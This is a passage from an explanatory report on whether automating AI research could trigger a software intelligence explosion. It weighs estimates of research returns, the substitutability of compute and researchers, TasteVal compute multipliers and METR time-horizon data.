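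Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate, giving computing power a weight of two thirds because that was roughly its share of research spending. They estimated that software efficiency grew by 1.1 log points a year. Dividing this by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.3, while dividing it by growth in the weighted input gives 0.96.

Tadepalli uses slower software progress, 0.92 log points a year, and staff growth of 0.86, so r is 1.07. Suppose that computing power for experiments grew fourfold a year, or 1.39 log points. With equal weights, research input grew by 1.12 log points, and r falls to 0.82. Other weights give:

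| Weight on computing power | r if efficiency grows 0.92 | r if efficiency grows 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| One quarter | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| One half | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Two thirds | 0.76 | 0.91 |

A weight of 11% on computing power is enough to bring r below 1 with the slower rate of software progress, compared with 46% with the faster rate. Neither the weight nor the rate of progress is known nearly well enough to tell whether r is above or below 1. These figures also describe a period when computing power was growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding it fixed would cut every estimate of r by a further two thirds, to below 1.

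The correction can move the estimate of r in either direction, depending on whether the analyst counts computations or full-sized experiments. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Leading models have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies cannot run many more of these experiments than before. If the number of such experiments had not grown at all and had a weight of one half, research input would have grown by only 0.43 log points a year, and r would be 2.1.

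The chess estimate partly avoids this problem because it measures input by the number of tests rather than developers. It is also the lowest of the software estimates. This is what we would expect if counting people inflates the other estimates, though one case cannot show that it does.

### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

More years of the same data would not easily settle the weights, because no statistical method can separate the effects of staff and computing power on progress when the two grow together. Erdil and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy, where research input and productivity rose almost in step. The 67 years of data were about as informative as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that research input had no effect on productivity.

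Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would break this link. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each improves the software. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, running experiments is less of a constraint than the table above implies.

Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, researchers could do most of their work on small models, and a fixed stock of chips would support many more experiments. Forethought cites some encouraging evidence. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

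They would also like to know how much software progress comes from better training data. If most of it does, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. This is hard to measure by studying past papers because the algorithms and the data changed together, but an experiment can change one and keep the other fixed.

Testing an algorithm at the largest scale is expensive because it requires as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge this, and also that good data could still be used in a bad model. One reader doubted the approach itself and suggested studying the real tasks that AI would have to automate and the obstacles to automating them. The two approaches answer different questions, since a laboratory could automate every task and still be slowed by a lack of chips.

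The random budgets seem the most useful of these proposals. They would measure the weight on computing power directly, and a company could try them for a few months at modest scale.

### When software is not the only loop

All the estimates so far concern whether software can accelerate by itself. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes a 2026 model in which software, chips and the rest of the economy improve one another. AI systems help design better algorithms and chips, both of which increase the supply of AI labour. AI systems also produce goods and services, and part of the extra income can be invested in more chips.

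Growth becomes explosive in this model if AI performs 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate doubles. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have historically diminished much more slowly for chips than elsewhere.

A simplified loop with only software and chips shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose that AI does a share f of the research in both fields and that σ is 1. The supply of AI labour grows at the combined rate of software and chip improvement, and research input grows f times as fast as that. Progress then accelerates if:

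f × (r for software + r for chips) > 1

Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chip density corresponds to an r of 5. If r for software is 0.82, software cannot explode by itself even with full automation, but software and chips together can do so with only 17% automation. Raising this r to 1.07 lowers the threshold only to 16.5%, so the exact value of r for software hardly matters once chips improve too, although it decides the outcome when hardware is fixed.

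Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the low threshold depends heavily on σ being 1. They believe that tasks only people can do create important bottlenecks in reality, and that AI would therefore have to keep taking over new tasks quickly for growth to become explosive.

Crossing the threshold is also a poor guide to timing. Just above it, output could take many decades to become infinite in the equations. In one illustrative calculation without bottlenecks, this happens within six years, given full automation of software research and a small amount elsewhere.

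## Counting computing power for experiments as a second input

The estimates of r that included computing power gave it a fixed weight, which assumes a σ of 1 between computing power and research labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. They got two answers from the same data. One implies that more research labour can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, and the other that it cannot do so at all.

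### Experiments and labour in one equation

Whitfill and Wu start from the Jones equation and apply the CES formula to experiments and labour:

R = [a · E^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour, and a is the weight on experiments. At first, L is simply the human staff. Whitfill and Wu then suppose that someone builds an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher and takes c units of computing power to run. Labour becomes:

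L = H + A · K/c

H is the number of human researchers and K is inference compute. The number of AI researchers is effective inference compute, A · K, divided by c. Whitfill and Wu hold everything except A fixed because they want to know what happens soon after such a system appears.

As A rises, AI researchers come to outnumber people, and L grows in proportion to A. The effect on R depends on σ.

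If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of experiment compute caps R at a^(1/ρ) times E. Once R is close to this cap, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as technology advances unless β is negative. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find, so a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

If σ is exactly 1, R equals E^a · L^(1−a) and grows in proportion to A^(1−a). The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^((1−a)·λ − β), so it rises if (1−a)·λ > β, or equivalently if (1−a)·r > 1. With equal weights, this requires r > 2.

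If σ is above 1, labour can eventually replace experiments. R ends up growing in proportion to A, and the condition is that r is above 1, as in the simplest model.

These conditions describe the long run, and a σ slightly below 1 may make little difference for years. With equal weights, R can at most double if σ is 0.5, but it can rise 512-fold if σ is 0.9. At 0.9, a laboratory's research input could grow a great deal before the cap mattered, even though the condition rules out an explosion.

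### Reading σ from what laboratories buy

Suppose a company wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost. If wages rise relative to the price of computing power, it will use more computing power per researcher, and how much more depends on σ. With w for the wage and p for the price of computing power, the CES formula implies:

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

If w/p doubles, a company with a σ of 0 keeps the same amount of computing power per researcher. With a σ of 1, it doubles its computing power per researcher, so its budget is split between computing power and salaries as before. With a σ of 2.58, it uses six times as much computing power per researcher, and its spending on computing power triples relative to salaries.

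Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from the accounts of DeepMind and, for three years, OpenAI, and filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced computing power at the rental rate for the chips each company probably used.

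Their figures for experiment compute are the weakest. Their only source was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year.

In the second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu replaced E with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is experiment compute divided by the computing power used to train leading models. This version reflects the view, which Davidson and Houlden share, that the most important experiments grow along with leading models. Whitfill and Wu allowed that researchers might learn from much smaller experiments, but this does not affect the estimate of σ as long as the usable size stays a constant fraction of the full size.

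| Sample or method | σ with raw computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted price of computing power | 0.89 | −0.13 |

σ cannot be negative in the model, so the estimate of −0.10 is most naturally read as zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. But its standard error is 0.42 after allowing for the guesswork in the data, so a σ of 0.5 would also fit. The estimate of 2.58 has a standard error of 0.66.

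### Why the same data give both answers

Over the decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. This suggests that computing power and labour are substitutes, because buyers who spend a larger share of their money on something as it gets cheaper are using it in place of something else.

A near-frontier experiment, however, became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. When buyers spend a larger share of their budget on something as its price rises, they evidently cannot easily replace it, so the same spending pattern now suggests that computing and labor are complements.

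Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the version with raw computing power. If it were correct, σ should stay the same after they control for the size of training runs, but it drops from 2.58 to about zero. This test is weaker than it looks because they had calculated experiment compute as a third of training compute, so controlling for training compute was bound to absorb most of the variation. That calculation also explains why the second version fits the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98.

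Another problem with the fixed ratio is that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes if experiment compute is always a third of training compute. The data therefore cannot show how companies respond to a change in that number, and the estimate depends on how staff numbers changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong for this reason.

The paper describes all its checks as qualitatively similar, but the σ of 0.89 in the table is below 1, while 2.58 is above it. The adjustment behind the 0.89 assumes that better software has also been making experiments cheaper, halving their cost every eight months. It looks incomplete because it appears to change the price of experiments but not the quantity, and software that halves the cost of an experiment also doubles the number a given chip can run. If prices and quantities followed steady trends, changing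 both gives a σ of roughly 1.5.

One critic calculated that this method values OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. An undercount would not bias σ if it were unrelated to relative prices, but that is hard to trust when the gap is more than thirtyfold. The method also assumes that fast-growing companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips, and that chip prices are competitive even though Nvidia dominates the market.

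Past growth in computing power and labour gives a rough check on the version with raw computing power. Another reader estimated that, over 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold, and the labour of people working on leading models at most 10,000-fold. If σ were well below 1, labour would by now be the scarce input, extra chips would be nearly worthless, and companies would be spending a smaller share of their money on them. Companies are instead spending a larger share, which supports a σ close to or above 1 for raw computing power. This is only weak evidence about σ for near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments may hardly have changed.

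### An earlier estimate from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, measured the two inputs for individual research projects instead of whole companies. They compared 136 published results on two standard tasks, classifying images and finding objects in them. They measured progress by how far each model improved on the accuracy of the baseline models other researchers were using at the time.

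The study measured computing power by the estimated amount used to train each model. For labour, it used a neural network trained to predict the citations and journal quality of machine learning papers from their authors' records, and took the network's internal score for each team as a measure of the team's skill. With both tasks combined, 1% more computing power was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more skill with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress.

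Across all their models, these figures imply that a cost-minimising company would spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on computing power. OpenAI's actual share in 2024 was well above that, at 59%, with $700 million spent on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts the share at about 75%, after counting only research staff and including their equity and a wider range of research costs. One possible explanation is that σ is above 1, in which case computing power would take a growing share of the budget as it became cheaper. Another is that language models need more computing power than image classifiers did.

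Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated σ and found values tightly clustered around 1. Their formula is an approximation that works best near 1, so it could miss a value far from 1. The computing power they measured also went into the finished model, and a larger model is usually more accurate even without new ideas. Some of what they attribute to research may therefore be the effect of scale. Still, their data contain real variation between projects in both inputs, unlike Whitfill and Wu's figures for near-frontier experiments.

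### The example laboratory with a fixed stock of experiments

In the example laboratory, people and AI systems together supply 13 times as much labour at the end of the year as at the start, while experiment compute does not grow. With equal weights on labour and experiments, and each input measured relative to its starting level, the results are:

| σ between labour and experiments | Rise in R | Rise in pace of progress (λ = 0.75) | Highest possible rise in R |
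|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold | No limit |
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 2.6-fold | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.9-fold | 1.6-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | None | None | None |

Even the most favourable estimate is less than half of the 13-fold rise in labour. With equal weights, R would rise only 7-fold even if labour could replace experiments perfectly, because half of the original research input came from experiments, which did not grow.

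At a σ of 0.5, multiplying the laboratory's labour by another thousand would raise R by less than 8%, because R is already close to the maximum that extra labour alone can achieve. At a σ of 1, the same increase would raise R another 32-fold.

The weight on experiments matters about as much as σ within the plausible range. If σ is 1 and experiments have a weight of one third, close to Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, R rises 5.5-fold. With a weight of two thirds, based on OpenAI's spending, R rises 2.4-fold.

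### Better software also makes experiments cheaper

In Whitfill and Wu's model, better software multiplies AI researchers but not experiments. But if a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can test twice as many models of that ability on the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives this as one of its main replies to the claim that a shortage of chips would prevent such an explosion. On this view, the number of experiments limits research, and that number can grow on a fixed stock of chips.

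In the formula, experiment compute E becomes A · E. Both inputs now grow with A, so R does too, without a cap, whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is then r above 1, even if labour and experiments are perfect complements. If software improves the two inputs at different rates and σ is below 1, the input that improves more slowly eventually determines how fast R can grow.

The size of this effect is easiest to see when σ is 1. Tadepalli's growth figures, with equal weights on staff and computing power, gave an r of 0.82. If better software increases only labour, a 1% rise in A raises R by 0.5%, and the strength of the feedback is 0.5 × 0.82, or 0.41. If it also increases experiments, R rises by 1% and the feedback strength is 0.82. Progress accelerates only when the feedback strength is above 1, so it slows in both cases, but much less in the second.

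However, the jump from 0.41 to 0.82 overstates the gain. The 0.82 estimate uses a count of physical computing power. If better software will reduce the computing power each experiment needs, it presumably did so in the past too, so research input grew faster than that count implies. Adding software progress of 0.92 log points a year to the growth of experiment compute raises the growth of R from 1.12 to 1.58 log points a year and lowers r to 0.58.

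With that r, the feedback is 0.58. This figure and 0.41 describe the same equation in different units, and both reach 1 under the same circumstances. Past progress already includes the benefit of experiments needing less compute, whether or not the analyst lists it separately. So when σ is 1, this reply adds nothing to the case for an explosion unless software begins to reduce the compute needed for experiments faster than it used to. The reply matters only when σ is below 1, because it then removes the cap.

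### Experiments that grow with the models

The version with near-frontier experiments addresses this. Better software lets a laboratory get more out of its experiment compute, but it also lets the laboratory train more advanced models with the same training compute. If experiments have to stay near the frontier as it advances, the two gains cancel, and the number of useful experiments and the cap on R do not change.

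A laboratory could avoid this by temporarily holding the ability of its leading models constant. It would then train models of that ability with less and less computing power, so each experiment on them would also need less. This could quickly produce very efficient AI researchers, which the laboratory could later use to design better models. The approach would work only if lessons from the older models still applied to the new ones.

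Forethought raises two further objections. First, researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a laboratory's computing power. Second, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Progress in algorithms should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck, but it has not.

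The second objection is strong against a σ near zero. Whitfill and Wu assume in their data that each company ran a constant number of near-frontier experiments. If experiments alone limited R, then R was constant too, and software efficiency could have grown steadily only if β is zero. A β of zero would mean that ideas have not been getting harder to find, contrary to almost every estimate. A σ near zero therefore fits companies' purchases of research inputs better than their gains in software efficiency, unless the important advances came from outside the companies.

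A higher σ fits the record more easily. Here are the three ways of counting experiments with σ at 1, equal weights and Tadepalli's growth rates for staff and software:

| Measure of experiments | r from past growth | Feedback with hardware fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Computing power times software efficiency | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Near-frontier experiments, number constant | 2.1 | 1.07 |

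The measure that sceptics of an explosion prefer gives the strongest feedback. It counts against an explosion only if one also believes that labour cannot replace near-frontier experiments.

Nobody has settled which measure is right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on computing power mixed because it is unclear whether the computing power needed for experiments grows in step with leading training runs.

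### Smarter and faster researchers

Economists usually estimate σ from what happens when firms add workers. AI systems doing research may also become smarter or think faster, and Forethought expects these gains to depend less on extra chips. A better researcher can choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and notice when a small test will do. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its typical one.

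Forethought's note responds to an argument by researchers at Epoch AI, who cited a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the inputs have equal weights and the formula is applied directly to the pace of progress, that value would cap the speed-up at about sixfold. Other economic estimates of σ range from 0.45 to 0.87 (ρ from −1.2 to −0.15) and imply caps from about 2-fold to 100-fold.

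Davidson finds a cap below 10-fold implausible because unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could do so much to improve the design of experiments. He also notes that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by factors of thousands. Over longer periods, firms adapt how they work to their inputs, and estimates of σ tend to be higher. His own range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, or a σ between 0.83 and 1.

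The two ends of this range give similar forecasts at first but diverge as labour grows. Ten times as much labour raises the pace 2.8-fold at a σ of 0.83 and 3.2-fold at a σ of 1. A thousand times as much raises it 10-fold and 32-fold respectively, and 100,000 times as much raises it 20-fold and 316-fold. Davidson concludes that a chip shortage would probably slow the later stages of an explosion but not prevent it from starting. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

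The range is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and it depends heavily on how much speed-up a person finds believable. But a test can measure whether better researchers need fewer experiments.

### Measuring how well AI systems use experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave human experts and AI systems the same eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The experts and AI systems described what they wanted to test, and a separate AI system, the same one for everybody, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The test therefore isolates the ability to design experiments and learn from them.

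At least two of the 24 experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and an AI system needed 20, the system had a "compute multiplier" of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model's advantage over an average researcher would be larger, since the standard was the best expert attempt.

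In the example laboratory, a multiplier of 2.3 would make a fixed stock of experiment compute worth 2.3 times as much:

| σ between labour and experiments | Rise in R from labour alone | Rise in R with experiments worth 2.3 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.7-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.9-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 0 | None | 2.3-fold |

Better judgement in choosing experiments helps most where experiments are scarcest. It doubles the laboratory's research input at a σ of 0.5 and accounts for the entire rise at a σ of 0. The calculation assumes that people chose all the experiments before and AI systems choose all of them now. It also counts better judgement twice if the laboratory already included it when counting its AI systems as 25,000 researcher-equivalents.

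The multiplier doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every three months since. At that pace, a fixed stock of chips would become equivalent to 16 times as many in a year, a larger increase than that in labour at the example laboratory. AI systems are reaching good results much sooner, but their final scores, regardless of the computing power they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout.

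More thinking can also replace some experiments, because an experiment with a predictable result does not need to be run. Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. The model used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently as before (the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain), and the total cost was 53% higher. It often predicted results and decided beforehand what would make it abandon an experiment. In a separate test, models closed about half of the gap between a naive guess at an experiment's score and the best possible prediction.

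These are direct signs that labour can stand in for computing power, which company accounts cannot provide. But they come from small tasks that each fit on one chip and have a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had not attempted this harder version, so it does not show how far ahead of or behind them the models would be.

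The 2.3 figure also refers to time on a single chip. A laboratory with thousands of chips runs many experiments at once, and someone who learns well from one result at a time may gain less from running them in parallel. The test also didn't include choosing which problems to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final entries, and it found none with a structurally new component. The experts' entries had none either, so the absence may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

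The tests also did not include experiments near the size of leading training runs, where the disagreement about σ is greatest. A researcher who chooses small experiments well may still not know which results will hold at a scale a million times larger.

Jaffe and Sherburn combined their trend with the analysis by Cunningham and colleagues, who had calculated how much AI progress must help research for the process to sustain itself. The threshold was 0.154 log points of research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. They estimated a value of about 0.09 from the uplift that AI companies had reported, not counting any gain from choosing better experiments. The recent trend on the TasteVal tasks adds 0.151 log points to effective experiment compute per point on the index.

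If AI systems direct all research and the trend holds at AI companies, the combined effect passes the threshold for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of better AI researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the effect passes the threshold only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate is that about a third of OpenAI's research spending goes to people.

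## Counting tasks instead of researchers

Tadepalli objects that adding up researcher-equivalents implies that enough first-year students could replace an outstanding researcher. Adding them up also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. His model of AI research, published in October 2026, counts tasks as well as workers, so no number of students can make up for a task that none of them can do.

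### Research as a set of tasks

Tadepalli adapted a 2019 model of a whole economy by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their model, machines can become extremely productive at some tasks, but growth then depends increasingly on the tasks that people still do. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to an AI laboratory, with inference compute in place of machines.

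In this model, AI systems can improve in capability or efficiency. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks they can do at all. Efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Multiplying efficiency by the stock of inference compute gives the supply of AI labour, X, in researcher-equivalents. Human researchers, H, can do every task.

On a task that AI can do, human and AI labour are perfect substitutes. Between tasks, σ is below 1, so a neglected task holds back the whole project. The laboratory does best by putting its AI systems on the tasks they can do and its people on the rest. Each automated task then receives X/α of labour, and each remaining task receives H/(1 − α). Research input is:

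R = [α · (X/α)^ρ + (1 − α) · (H/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the CES formula with weights that shift as AI systems learn new tasks. It applies as long as each automated task receives more labour than each of the others, which means that α is below X/(H + X). Above that point, the laboratory would do better to move some people onto automated tasks until every task received the same amount of labour. R would then equal H + X, so simple addition is correct once AI can do a large enough share of the tasks.

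The formula also applies to the students. If X stands for students who can do 90% of research tasks, and the laboratory employs nobody else, then H and R are both zero, however many students there are.

### Why both kinds of progress are necessary

If efficiency improves but capability does not, AI labour becomes abundant on the same limited set of tasks. R then approaches a ceiling:

highest possible R = H · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

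With half of the tasks automated, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour as it would if people did every task. If σ were zero, the ceiling would be exactly twice the human staff. At a σ of 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, the ceiling is 5.9 times the staff, because very good work on the automated tasks partly makes up for less work on the others.

Capability without efficiency fails for a different reason. AI systems that can do more tasks have to spread the same labour over all of them, and R can never exceed H + X. At the start of the year, the example laboratory has 1,000 people and 1,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labour. If its AI systems can do half of all research tasks, R is already at this limit of 2,000, so raising the share to 90% doesn't increase it.

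By the end of the year, AI labour has grown to 25,000 researcher-equivalents. How much this helps depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, which stays constant within each row:

| Share of tasks AI can do | R at the start | R after a year | Rise in R | Highest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,650 | 2,020 | 1.2-fold | 2,090 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 4,900 | 2.45-fold | 5,900 |
| 75% | 2,000 | 14,300 | 7.1-fold | 35,000 |
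| 90% | 2,000 | 24,200 | 12-fold | 367,000 |
| 96.2% or more | 2,000 | 26,000 | 13-fold | 4 million or more |

With half of the tasks automated, R can rise at most threefold, and the laboratory has already achieved most of that gain. With λ at 0.75, its pace of progress doubles. With 90% of tasks automated, the pace rises 6.5-fold, close to the 6.8-fold that simple addition predicts.

Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, 25,000 researcher-equivalents should contribute as much as 25,000 extra people, but in the table they contribute only as much as 3,900 when AI can do half of the tasks. Multiplying the number of copies by 25 therefore gives the right answer only if AI can do nearly all the work.

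### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli assumes that as software technology A advances, efficiency rises in proportion to A^η and the human-only share of tasks, 1 − α, falls in proportion to A^(−μ). If hardware and staff stay fixed, AI labour grows as A^η, and the ceiling that human labour sets on R grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, R grows at the slower of these two rates.

Substituting each rate into the Jones equation gives the growth rate of A. It is proportional to A^(λη − β) if AI labour is the slower of the two, and to A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β) if the human ceiling is. Progress keeps accelerating only if both exponents are positive, or equivalently:

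r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the familiar r applied to the efficiency of running AI systems. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The lower of the two determines the long-run outcome.

Forethought's analysis starts from AI systems that can already do all AI research. In Tadepalli's model, the automated share of tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it, and an explosion is still possible if the share that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. That condition is easier to check against current data because automation is already under way.

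### From task lengths to an automated share

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish such a task in minutes.

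Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The automated share is then the fraction of working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon. In his sample of 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours, and tasks longer than eight hours account for 37%.

To extend this beyond the sample, he fits a Pareto curve, under which the human-only share falls in proportion to h^(−k), where h is the horizon. His estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, however long the horizon already is. The capability returns can then be calculated from growth rates:

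r_C = (k · s · growth of h) / ((1 − σ) · growth of R)

The factor s is the fraction of horizon growth that came from better software. The rest came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if hardware were fixed. The efficiency returns are the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research input. Both calculations assume that AI did little of the research in the past, so they use the growth of laboratories' staff for R.

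| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of the uncertainty it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, log points a year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research staff, log points a year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Growth of the time horizon, log points a year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |
| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Spread of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
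| σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

The last column shows what fraction of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs would disappear if the input were known exactly. The fractions don't add up to 100% because some of the uncertainty comes from combinations of inputs.

### Efficiency as the narrower constraint

With the baseline values, r_E is 1.07 and r_C is 3.45, so both conditions hold. Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E and 0.60 to 8.22 for r_C.

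| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

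The baseline for efficiency growth combines four estimates. Half the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that the price of running open models falls by 1.17 log points a year after adjusting for hardware. Two estimates of the fall in compute needed to train language and vision models are similar, at 0.99 and 0.92. The fourth is only 0.09, because it excludes innovations whose benefit depended on training at larger scale. If the baseline used only that figure, r_E would be about 0.1. Leaving it out and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise r_E to about 1.26.

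Whether to include the low estimate is debatable. If training runs stopped growing, laboratories would lose the gains from using existing methods at larger scale, but they could still invent methods that work better at the current scale. Averaging the four estimates hides this choice, which matters more than any of the capability inputs.

Progress in capability can still matter a great deal over the next year or so. Suppose the example laboratory's AI systems can do half of the tasks at the start of the year, and software progress shrinks the human-only share at Tadepalli's baseline rate. Over the year, that share falls from 50% to 16%, and R rises about 10-fold instead of 2.45-fold. If k is 0.52, the share falls to 32% and R rises 5.4-fold.

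### How well task length measures automation

Task length is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the assumption of a sharp cutoff is wrong for individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

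The horizon also varies greatly with the kind of work. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main developers reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. In a set of freelance programming jobs also mentioned in the note, the higher-paid ones, which presumably take longer, were no harder for AI.

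A constant gap of this kind would not change r_C, which depends only on how fast the horizon grows. If horizons on real research were always a fiftieth of those on METR's tasks, the human-only share would be larger today, but it would shrink at the same rate once horizons reached the Pareto tail. METR has found similar growth rates in several other fields, which supports Tadepalli's approach.

The approach would fail if some kinds of research work did not follow the trend. METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks, including designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so AI systems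 may improve more slowly at tasks that require judgement.

If AI could never do a fifth of research work, R could never exceed 62 times the human staff at a σ of 0.61, and a self-sustaining explosion would be impossible. Reaching that limit would still be a 31-fold rise from the example laboratory's starting point. A small set of tasks that AI can't do can therefore rule out an explosion in the long run without much affecting the next few years.

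Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### A thin sample of long tasks

The estimate of k is based on 15 tasks longer than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticized the original set for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models were improving in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more.

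The missing long tasks probably make k too high. Research projects often last for months, and a sample that stops at 18.5 hours makes long tasks look rarer than they are. Tadepalli acknowledges the cutoff. The low end of his range for k comes from fitting the same data above one hour instead of four.

How fast the horizon grows also depends on which tasks are used. Since 2023, it has doubled every 131 days on the expanded task set and every 165 days on the original one. Tadepalli uses the 131-day figure. The trend since 2019 is slower, with a doubling time of 196 days.

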